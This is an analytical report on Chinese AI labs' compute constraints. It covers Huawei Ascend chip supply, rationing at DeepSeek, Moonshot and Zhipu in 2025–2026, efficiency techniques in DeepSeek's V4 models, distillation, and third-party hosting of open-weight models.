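DeepSeek also estimated that each chip brings in about 118 yuan (roughly $18) an hour at off-peak prices. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000, a 950DT that stayed busy would earn back its purchase price in about seven weeks, not counting electricity and the rest of the server. A lab would buy as many chips as it could get at that return, so supply, rather than cost, is probably the limit. DeepSeek took its measurements on the 950DT, the version that needs HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of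 those in 2026. DeepSeek didn't say how many it has.

Analysts disagree about how good Huawei's software has become. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis describe Huawei's ecosystem as already mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI puts Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia when they can. DeepSeek's results support Shan and Patel's view for inference, but those results come from one model tuned by one of the most skilled engineering teams in China. Other labs may not do as well, even with the published code.

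### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 chips. By the chips' specifications, the Huawei system has about 1.6 times the arithmetic speed of the GB200 rack, twice the memory bandwidth and almost four times the memory. It can easily hold a model the size of Kimi K3, which won't fit in a standard server of H200s.

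This suits the mixture-of-experts models that Chinese labs favour. A provider can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips must then exchange many messages, but the messages are tiny, so the speed of any single link matters less. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems, and that good engineering could narrow the difference in real performance.

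The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is due at the end of 2026 with up to 8,192 chips. Huawei can't connect them all at full speed, as Nvidia does within a rack, so distant chips communicate through shared links that may become congested. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this reduces performance, such as how fast one half of the system can send data to the other.

Linking chips into larger systems also doesn't increase the supply of chips. Even under McGuire's most aggressive assumptions, Huawei could build fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia builds nearly 300,000 racks.

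Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has had 81,000 H100-equivalents since August 2026. The estimate is based mostly on satellite images. Epoch AI infers each building's electrical power from its cooling equipment, and counts the building as running when the fans are visibly turning. The site has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

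Horinger can do about as much arithmetic as 450 GB200 racks. If its chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's, it could serve between 50,000 and 200,000 software engineers who each used $300 of Kimi K2.6 a day. The lower number comes from SemiAnalysis' measurements and the higher one from Epoch AI's formulas. If people used AI at the rate Meta's staff did, the same site could serve more than a million of them.

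### Demand is growing faster than supply

China's demand for AI computing power grew 417% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while supply grew 128%, according to figures from the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology in Caixin's *How U.S. Tech Blockade Sparked China's AI Chip Boom* (2026). Demand was therefore 5.2 times its level a year earlier and supply 2.3 times, so if the two had matched in early 2025, supply would have covered only 44% of demand by early 2026. The real shortfall could be smaller, because demand is hard to measure and may be overcounted when buyers who can't get chips ask several suppliers at once.

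American companies also spend far more on new capacity. McGuire said that US cloud providers invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, and cited a Goldman Sachs projection that this will rise to nine times by 2027. These figures cover the companies that own the data centres. No comparable figures exist for the labs, many of which rent from them. McGuire attributes the gap to Chinese companies being unable to buy enough chips. The $35 billion of orders for Nvidia's graphics cards fits that explanation, since it suggests that Chinese companies have the money to spend more.

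Some of the shortage comes from chips going unused. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, found that advanced capacity was scarce in July while some weaker chips sat idle because of incompatible software, poor scheduling and a mismatch between owners and customers. DeepSeek's published code could bring some idle Ascend chips into service, but only those similar enough to the 950 to run it.

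## What happened when Chinese labs offered their best models to the public?

Demand for computing power in China is growing much faster than supply, so labs there are likely to struggle to serve popular models. Since early 2025, several have restricted their services after a model became popular, and most blamed a lack of computing power. However, American labs have introduced some of the same restrictions, and any lab can run short of chips for a few weeks if it underestimates demand.

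### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and within a week its free app was the most downloaded in the American App Store. On 27 January the company restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. On 6 February it stopped selling credit for its API, through which developers pay to use its models by the token, and said it was short of server resources. Developers could still use credit they had already bought, and sales resumed on 25 February.

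The stoppage lasted less than three weeks and came right after a launch that surprised almost everyone, so a burst of demand explains it at least as well as a lasting shortage does.

### The spring of 2026

A year later the restrictions spread across the industry and lasted for months. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) names eight companies that limited access, suffered overloads or raised prices. Caixin labels its summary as AI-generated, so some details may be slightly inaccurate.

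| Company | Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | January | Cut sales of its coding subscription to 20% of their earlier level |
| Alibaba | Spring Festival | Suspended non-essential work in its Qwen unit to free computing power for AI models |
| ByteDance | Spring Festival | Switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant to save chips |
| Zhipu | February–March | Raised API and subscription prices |
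| DeepSeek | Late March | Suffered an outage of nearly 12 hours |
| Alibaba Cloud | April | Stopped selling its basic coding package, while the premium one often sold out |
| Zhipu | 13 April | Gave refunds to coding subscribers |

Tencent and Baidu also set periodic quotas on heavy use of their cloud services. The DeepSeek outage is weaker evidence than the rest, because services also fail for reasons unrelated to chips.

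Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out long tasks for its user. He said such agents use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. That would explain why so many of the restrictions fell on coding subscriptions, which charge the same flat fee whether a customer runs an agent all day or asks a few questions.

Moonshot ran short of capacity months before Kimi K3. After it released K2.5 early in the year, API quota, measured in tokens per minute, quickly became scarcer, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). Some business customers made commitments and prepayments in the tens of millions of dollars to get priority. These sums were large for Moonshot, whose annual recurring revenue, roughly its current monthly income times twelve, had only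 just passed $100 million.

ByteDance's problem was that most people used Doubao for free. 每日经济新闻's *月之暗面Kimi称算力紧缺* (2026) links to the newspaper's reports from May that the app, with 345 million monthly users, could no longer cover its computing bills and was introducing paid plans at 68 to 500 yuan (about $10 to $76). However, ByteDance might have introduced them even with plenty of chips, since companies often start charging for free products.

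### The pause on Kimi K3 subscriptions

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and paused new consumer subscriptions late on 19 July. In a statement reprinted in full in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), Moonshot said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its estimate, so it would use all its existing computing power to serve current subscribers. It promised to expand capacity at full speed and to sell new subscriptions in stages as chips arrived.

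Current subscribers could still renew or upgrade, according to Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription Plan Adjustments* (2026), which Moonshot published the next day. The pause therefore capped the number of subscribers more tightly than the amount they could use. The API, which charges per token instead of a flat fee, also stayed open.

Moonshot tried to change its prices at the same time. Until then, one membership had covered both the Kimi app and the coding tool. 虎嗅's *Kimi刚登顶，就跟Anthropic学坏了* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to sell them separately, replace the 199-yuan plan with one at 269 yuan, and add a top plan at 1,399 yuan. The existing 699-yuan plan would have included a third less coding use. Users complained that they were paying more for less, and Moonshot withdrew the new plans for revision. It said in its notice that the plans weren't on sale because computing capacity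 was limited.

New users still couldn't subscribe on 23 July, according to the DoNews column *Kimi K3其实“贱卖”了* (2026), which also described queues, interrupted tasks and slow replies after the launch. Graham Barlow, a reviewer, wrote in TechRadar's *I tried to test China's newest ChatGPT rival but couldn't get in* that he couldn't use the app on 27 July because too many people were already using it. So the overload lasted at least 11 days from the release. Moonshot announced the pause without setting a reopening date, and it isn't clear when it resumed normal sales.

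In ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026), Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, said Moonshot's pause on new subscriptions showed that it didn't have enough chips for the surge. But he thought the main reason was more likely that Moonshot hadn't foreseen how popular K3 would be. Both can be true, because a lab with spare chips can absorb demand it didn't forecast.

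K3 also made the problem worse by doing more work than users wanted. 虎嗅 says that it tended to loop over a task and keep revising nearly finished work, and that heavy users exhausted even the 699-yuan plan.

Something similar happened to paying subscribers in October. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 24 October, and by the early hours of 26 October it had apologised to subscribers for throttling them and using up their quotas unnecessarily, according to 凤凰网's *Kimi就K3.1 Pro限流致歉* (2026). It gave them back up to a quarter of their monthly quota, about a week's use. Its remedy was to make the model call fewer needless sub-agents (copies of itself that handle parts of a task) and write shorter output. Some of the shortage therefore came from waste that Moonshot could reduce without adding chips.

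### DeepSeek's limits on free users

On 15 November 2026, users of DeepSeek's free app and website began to run into new limits, which DeepSeek attributed in its notices to insufficient computing power. Some used up a daily quota in under two hours, and DeepSeek capped a single message at around 40,000 characters, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). It also stopped users from resuming old conversations. The cut-off was seven days without activity in one notice and 72 hours in another, quoted in 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), so DeepSeek may have tightened the rule within days. When a user uploaded a long file, the service read only the first 20 pages or 10,000 tokens.

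These rules restrict the requests that take the most capacity to serve: long messages and files, and old conversations whose KV cache DeepSeek has to store or rebuild. Restricting them could save DeepSeek a lot of capacity while hardly affecting someone who asks a short question. People who use the model to revise a thesis or keep up a role-play for weeks were affected much more.

By 17 November DeepSeek hadn't announced a general quota policy or said whether it would lift the limits. It didn't offer consumers a paid plan either, although some said they would buy one. An industry insider told Yicai Global that the company may have to make trade-offs between model training, the paid API and free chat. Users had already found code on the website for managing quotas, along with references to a coding plan, so the limits could also be a step towards charging.

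### Speed and reliability

Days after K3's launch, Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that many users found the model noticeably slower than the best American models. In Epoch AI's spot checks in May, Moonshot's service for its previous model had kept pace with GPT-5.5.

An overloaded cluster could explain the change, but so could K3's size, which is 2.8 times that of K2.6. K3 also writes more on each task, and users can't easily tell whether a long wait comes from slow output or a longer answer. Complaints about speed are therefore weaker evidence about Moonshot's chip supply than the closed subscriptions are.

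High speeds can also be misleading because they cover only the requests a provider accepts. This is true of the 138 tokens per second that DeepSeek measured for V4.1 Flash on Huawei chips. A provider can keep its service fast for most customers by turning others away, which is roughly what Moonshot said it was doing for its subscribers in July. A fair comparison of tokens per second would therefore need to include how many people each service refused.

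DeepSeek's status page recorded eight incidents between the start of October and 16 November that affected its chat service or the APIs for V4 Pro and V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). That is about one every six days. The count doesn't show how long the incidents lasted, and some may have been trivial. The March outage lasted twelve hours, which by itself would limit availability over a three-month period to about 99.4%. American services also go down, so a fair comparison needs the number and length of incidents on both sides.

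### Launch surge or lasting shortage?

In November 2023, almost three years before Moonshot did the same, OpenAI paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT Plus for about a month because usage after its developer conference had exceeded its capacity, even though it faced no export controls. Anthropic rationed usage in 2026. It cut quotas at peak hours, as Epoch AI noted, and on 4 April the head of its coding tool, Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would no longer cover third-party tools such as OpenClaw. Caixin attributes that decision to the same problem Zhipu described, agents that used far more tokens than a subscription paid for. A lab may limit flat-fee customers because it loses money on them, whether or not it has chips to spare.

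Low prices could also produce queues without any unusual shortage of chips. This is a poor explanation for K3's API, since Moonshot charged more than three times as much for input as it had for K2.6 and nearly four times as much for output. Other companies found the model worth hosting without charging more. Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter by 27 July, most at Moonshot's own price. Low prices explain the subscriptions better, and they explain DeepSeek's free chat best, because a free service can attract more use than any lab is willing to supply.

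Demand also grew quickly. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in March and $300 million by mid-June, according to 虎嗅. If that pace continued for a year, revenue would grow about fortyfold, faster than any lab, American or Chinese, could add chips.

But Moonshot started from a small base. More than 70% of its June revenue, or at least $210 million a year, came from businesses using the API. At the price per token that Epoch AI used for Apple's engineers, that revenue would pay for roughly 550,000 output tokens per second. Even at the lower output that SemiAnalysis' measurements imply, 18 GB200 racks, or about 1,300 chips, could generate them. Busy hours might need three times as many. The estimate leaves out free users and subscribers, who probably get more tokens for their money, and K3 needs more hardware per token than K2.6. Even so, the load is small compared with the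 hundreds of thousands of chips that a leading American lab can use. Such a lab could probably handle a sudden tripling of demand by moving chips from research to serving for a few weeks. Moonshot, which had far fewer chips to move, stopped accepting new subscribers.

Money wasn't obviously the obstacle. Moonshot had raised more than $3.9 billion during 2026 by the time K3 came out, and 虎嗅 reported that it was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. Moonshot had customers it couldn't serve and said it was trying to buy or rent more chips. How quickly it could do so depended on what was for sale to a Chinese company and on how long any lab needs to bring new hardware into service.

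DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 15 November, more than any other model there. That is about 98 million tokens per second, roughly a twelfth of Google's rate in May. The comparison is rough because the OpenRouter figure excludes use through DeepSeek's own app and by customers who buy directly from DeepSeek, but includes tokens served by other companies, since anyone can host the model.

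Token counts are also a poor guide to the number of chips required. If 97% of the prompt text was already in the cache, as in the tests DeepSeek published, just over a hundred of Huawei's newest chips could process all of it, though generating the answers would take additional chips. Uncached text takes far more compute to process, so DeepSeek could top the OpenRouter ranking and still run out of capacity for free chat.

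A launch surge should affect one company at a time and ease within weeks, as curiosity fades and the lab adds capacity. In a lasting shortage, limits appear at many companies at once and persist between launches. They also continue after price rises, because the lab still can't get enough chips to serve everyone who will pay the new price. DeepSeek's trouble in February 2025 looks like a surge, but the spring of 2026 looks like a shortage. Zhipu restricted sales in January, raised prices in February and March, and was still refunding customers in April, while larger companies with their own data centres were also rationing.

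That shortage wasn't only Chinese, since token use was outgrowing serving capacity worldwide. Caixin points out that Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC's most advanced factories, and new ones won't start production until 2027 or 2028. Because every lab faces this shortage, rationing by Chinese labs doesn't by itself show that export controls had an effect. The severity of the rationing is better evidence. In 2026 Anthropic restricted what its subscribers could do and when, whereas Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers and Zhipu cut sales by 80%.

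The K3 pause probably happened because demand surged when Moonshot had little spare capacity. Its API quotas were already tight by March, and 48 hours of unexpected demand in July filled the cluster. DeepSeek's November limits are harder to attribute to a launch, because the latest V4.1 Flash was already four weeks old, judging by its version number. Even so, the limits don't prove that DeepSeek lacked chips for paying customers. It kept its API running and restricted free users, and a company that wanted to start charging would have had reason to do the same.

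## Can more efficient models make up for fewer chips?

DeepSeek limited its free users in November 2026 even though it had designed its main model, V4.1 Flash, to be cheap to run. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's own paper, reports that the model needs about a quarter as much KV cache in chip memory as its predecessor for the same text. Savings like this let each chip serve more people, but they narrow the gap with the frontier labs only if those labs save less.

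### Fewer weights per token

The computation a mixture-of-experts model needs for each token depends on how many weights it activates, not on how many it has. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights and activates 37 billion of them per token. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its weights for every token. Running either model takes fewer operations, but the ratio should still be about ten to one.

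The chips still have to store all 671 billion of V3's weights. They also have to exchange data in every layer, because the experts that a token needs usually sit on other chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that with ordinary 400-gigabit network links, this traffic alone would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user. With the links inside a GB200 rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are idealised, but they show that labs with older hardware get less performance from these models. Kimi K3 has the same problem on a larger scale, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on systems with at least 64 connected chips.

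### Remembering less of the text

Attention heads compare tokens in parallel, and DeepSeek's first method for shrinking the KV cache was to have all the heads in a layer share one short compressed record per token. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516, according to Zhao and colleagues. A session of 128,000 tokens therefore takes 9 gigabytes on V3 and 66 on Llama.

Sparse attention reduces the computation needed to compare each new token with earlier ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the indexer, that quickly scores all the earlier tokens for relevance. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality, and the model scored four points higher than its predecessor on one independent test of reasoning over long documents.

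The indexer still has to scan the whole text for each new token, and the full cache has to stay in memory because any earlier token might be selected next. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) reports that at long contexts the scan takes up most of the time spent generating text. Memory limited the researchers' server to six simultaneous requests at 128,000 tokens and two at 195,000.

DeepSeek's V4 models, released in 2026, therefore shrink the cache itself. In some layers, V4 merges the records of several neighbouring tokens into one, then reads only a selection of the merged records. In others, it merges many more tokens into each record and reads every merged record. All layers also keep uncompressed records of the most recent tokens, which usually matter most.

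V4.1 Flash goes further by letting several layers share one cache. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a fortieth of the 35 kilobytes Kimi K2.6 needs. A session of 128,000 tokens needs 114 megabytes plus a small store of recent tokens that doesn't grow, compared with 4.5 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6.

V4.1 Flash also saves about half the arithmetic of prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. For most of a prompt, it runs only the first 20 of its 40 layers and derives the later layers' shared cache from the 20th layer's output. It activates 8 billion weights per token while reading and 16 billion while writing. This suits agents, which read many more tokens than they write.

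### Fewer bits per number

Storing weights in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the memory they occupy and the time needed to fetch them. This rounding can make a model worse, so Moonshot simulated it during the later stages of K3's training to let the weights adapt. DeepSeek did the same for V4's experts, and for V4.1 Flash it extended the method to the cache, which it says degraded performance marginally.

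*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) notes that existing chips multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. For now, reducing weights to 4 bits therefore relieves a shortage of memory more than a shortage of computing power.

### What the 73% and 90% savings measure

The best-known efficiency claim for V4 is that it needs 73% fewer operations per token and 90% less KV cache than V3.2. In its report, DeepSeek estimates these savings only for the larger model, V4-Pro, with a context of one million tokens. For the smaller V4-Flash, the estimated savings at that length are 90% and 93%. A summary on Nvidia's developer blog repeats the 73% and 90% without mentioning the context length.

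The length matters because more efficient attention saves the most computation on very long texts. DeepSeek trained V3.2's sparse attention on sequences of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of the length used in the comparison. On a short prompt, V4-Pro probably needs more arithmetic than V3.2, because it has 49 billion active weights and V3.2 has about 37 billion. At the 25,000 tokens that Epoch AI takes as typical for coding agents, the saving in operations should be well below 73%. The cache saving probably shrinks less on shorter texts, because V4 compresses older tokens at any length.

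DeepSeek calculates that the number of operations V4.1 Flash needs to write one token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

Savings in a model's design don't reach users until engineers have adapted the serving software. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold performance improvement in 26 days, mostly because the model ran so badly at first. DeepSeek's own software for running experts, which overlaps calculation with communication, was 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

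### DeepSeek's service in February 2025

DeepSeek published figures for its whole service over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. The Decoder reported that the service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. According to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*, V3 and R1 ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips.

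A service that had recently topped the American App Store ran on about 1,800 chips on average and 2,200 at the busiest time. Each chip produced about 1,070 output tokens per second, averaged over the day and across all chips, including those processing prompts. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $87,100 a day, or 52 cents per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output.

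DeepSeek calculated the 545% theoretical profit margin by pricing every token at R1's rates, although much of the use was free. The chip count is more informative because it shows that an efficient lab could serve a very popular model with a small fraction of the chips a leading American lab had. DeepSeek moved chips from serving to research and training at night, so it had spare capacity at some hours, but the service had run short of servers only weeks earlier.

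Other engineers matched this performance in about two months. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (May 2025) reported that the team behind SGLang, an open-source serving program, had done so on 96 H100s. Anyone with H100s, including American companies with far more of them than DeepSeek, could then use the same methods.

### Why a shared saving leaves the gap alone

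Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) generalizes this point. If a follower has a tenth of the frontier's compute and both sides become three times more efficient, the follower still has a tenth of the frontier's effective compute. Efficiency gains narrow the gap only if they are larger for the lab with less compute. The tenfold figure is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways a follower could gain more from efficiency than its rivals.

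A lab with fewer chips could invent better methods. Scarcity pushes labs to be economical, and a radical design takes less compute to try when the training run is small. DeepSeek's compressed cache fits this pattern. However, labs need a lot of compute to test ideas at scale, and some ideas pay off more in larger training runs. Frontier labs also pay better. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Compute-rich companies also produced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that neither side has an advantage in inventing methods, or that frontier labs perhaps do.

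A follower could also copy the leaders' methods. After OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. But leaders can copy followers too, and more easily when the followers publish their methods and weights. DeepSeek's V4 uses a technique for stabilising attention that DeepSeek credits partly to OpenAI, while DeepSeek's sparse attention is open to everyone, and Zhipu already uses it in GLM-5.2. Even a follower that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, and the frontier would advance in the meantime.

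The third route is distillation, where a lab trains its model on a stronger one's outputs. This helps followers more than frontier labs, which have no stronger public model to learn from. It also needs little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models.

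### How much distillation saves

Distillation can also reduce inference costs if a lab serves the small model instead of the large one. Epoch AI illustrates the limits of distillation with R1 and four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
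| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32B model does only slightly less arithmetic per token than R1, but it needs far less memory because it isn't a mixture of experts and has no idle blocks to store. The 14B model does about 2.6 times less arithmetic than R1 and scores 10 points lower on AIME and 12 points lower on GPQA. The 7B model does about 5 times less arithmetic and scores 24 points lower on AIME. The smallest model does 25 times less arithmetic and solves barely a third as many AIME problems as R1. Most of this loss doesn't show up on MATH, which is easy enough that even the 7B model scores almost 93%.

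Epoch AI's other evidence points to similar savings. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, partly thanks to distillation. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. The first example is about training data and the second about model size. From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap several-fold but doesn't close a tenfold one.

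Frontier labs can also make distillation harder by keeping their best models private or choosing who can use them, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for its model to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

Epoch AI's argument is stronger for the race to build the best model than for serving users. A lab that wants to serve a million people with a model of a given ability needs a certain number of chips, however many its rivals have. If the lab makes that model twice as efficient to run, it can serve them with half the chips, even if OpenAI makes the same gain.

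Some savings may also help Chinese labs more than American ones. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, so a much smaller KV cache is more useful to a lab that relies on Huawei's chips. The size of this advantage is hard to judge, because the frontier labs don't publish their designs and may already use similar methods.

### Falling prices for the same ability

Prices are a rough guide to how quickly the number of chips needed for a given level of ability falls. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median model price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But the two medians cover different models, and a newer model may use many more tokens per task.

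In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then compared models with similar scores. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science and mathematics questions. The trend looked similar for software engineering but rested on only 21 data points.

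Part of that decline came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. After adjusting for both, Gundlach and colleagues attributed about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms, including distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. This rate is more relevant for a follower that can't buy the newest chips.

Suppose a frontier lab needs 100 chips to serve a new level of ability when it first reaches it. If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, a follower that arrives four months later needs about 69 chips for the same service, and one that arrives seven months later needs about 53. At that rate, making up a tenfold shortage would take a little over two years. If prices fell tenfold a year and the full decline reflected savings in chips, the follower would need about 46 chips after four months and 26 after seven.

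The price of the strongest models may fall faster than that. Among models with the highest scores on the science questions, it fell 31-fold a year. At that rate, the follower would need only 13 chips after seven months, which nearly makes up for a tenfold shortage. But the 31-fold figure covers one score range on one benchmark, and some of the fall probably came from shrinking profit margins.

### Spending the savings

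Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because labs built larger models that reasoned for longer. On the science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and middling scores, while closed models held most of the top scores. Followers that want to compete at the top therefore tend to spend their savings from efficiency on larger models and longer reasoning.

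| Model | Released | Total weights | Active weights per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion |

(V4.1 Flash also has 196 billion weights in lookup tables, which DeepSeek keeps in ordinary server memory.)

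Moonshot said at launch that K3 turned compute into ability about 2.5 times more efficiently than *Kimi K2* (2025), but K3 also has more than three times as many active weights. Excluding the compute used for attention, the same cluster could process only about a third as many new prompt tokens with K3 as with K2.6. That probably contributed to the shortage that closed subscriptions in July. Moonshot also set K3 to reason at maximum effort by default. Moonshot says K3's new attention method makes decoding up to 6.3 times faster, but that figure, like V4's savings, applies at contexts of a million tokens.

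Longer reasoning can use up the savings of a smaller model too. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger token budget. V4-Flash has 13 billion active weights, a little over a quarter of V4-Pro's, so it would save no computation if it needed four times as many tokens.

V4.1 Flash is the best evidence that a lab can use efficiency gains to reduce the compute it needs. DeepSeek says that the base version matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the weights, and estimates that the finished model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks. If that estimate is roughly right, a follower could meet most everyday demand with a small model, which is close to what Graylin argues.

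The remaining tasks tend to require expert knowledge. DeepSeek acknowledges that it trails what it calls giant models on scientific agent tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports the same pattern for an unusually efficient open model with 23 billion active weights. The model ranks first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent benchmarks but trails on expert-level science. A follower that wants to match the frontier on research may therefore need a model as large as K3, and the chips to serve it.

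## Can open weights and rented computers supply the missing capacity?

A lab without enough chips to serve a model the size of K3 can use someone else's. It can publish the weights so that other companies can run the model and sell access, or rent computers in countries where Nvidia is allowed to sell its best chips. Publishing the weights uses none of the lab's chips, but the hosts get most of the money. Renting lets the lab keep its customers, but it depends on American rules that became much stricter in November 2026.

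### How much other companies already serve

Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for businesses, announced in July that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, up from 15 trillion a year earlier (Fireworks 2026). That is about 460 million per second, more than a third of the rate Google reported in the spring. Cloutier and colleagues put Fireworks' volume at twice that of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

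Most of these tokens must be cheap. Fireworks reported annualised revenue of just over $1 billion, or roughly 7 cents per million tokens, while Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6. Most of the 40 trillion were probably cached prompt tokens or tokens processed by small models.

The total also doesn't show how much comes from Chinese models. Eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla. But Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that OpenRouter carries only 5–10% of the world's tokens and attracts mostly start-ups. The firm also says that 95% of Fireworks' volume comes from models fine-tuned on customers' own data, and that OpenRouter doesn't host these models.

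Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* breaks down by model the part of Fireworks' traffic that comes through OpenRouter. Models from six Chinese companies account for at least 24% of the tokens and about 70% of the estimated revenue. Kimi K3.1 Pro alone brings in 54% of the revenue from 7.6% of the tokens. Chinese models therefore probably contribute more to hosts' income than token rankings suggest, at least among customers who use unmodified models.

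### Kimi K3 on other companies' chips

Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, 11 days after the launch and eight days after it stopped accepting new subscribers. The files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Other companies couldn't download the model during those 11 days, so they could do little to relieve the launch surge. K3.1 Pro's weights also came out 11 days after its launch. Third-party hosting can help with a lasting shortage, but it comes too late for the first wave of demand unless the lab releases the weights at launch.

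Hosts also serve a different market, because they sell tokens to developers. Someone who wanted a Kimi subscription in July or free DeepSeek chat in November couldn't simply switch to Fireworks. But the API is still the larger part of Moonshot's business.

Most of the first seven hosts of K3 on OpenRouter charged Moonshot's own price. That is a little surprising, because hosts don't have to recover the cost of training. They may have been short of suitable chips, or they may have been passing on a fee to Moonshot. Fireworks lists K3.1 Pro at $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens, less than the $15 Moonshot charged for K3's output. Customers pay much less per token on average, because 99% of the tokens are input and 96% of the input comes from cache, according to Vantage's figures. That brings the average price to 89 cents per million. Output accounts for only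 about 15% of the bill, so a host trying to win agent customers would do better to cut the price of cached input than the price of output.

A well-equipped host should be able to serve K2.6 faster than its developer, Moonshot, does, since GB200 racks can run the model at well above the 35 tokens per second of Moonshot's own service. But faster settings serve far fewer users per chip, so hosts that charge Moonshot's price have little reason to use them.

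### Licences that ask for a share

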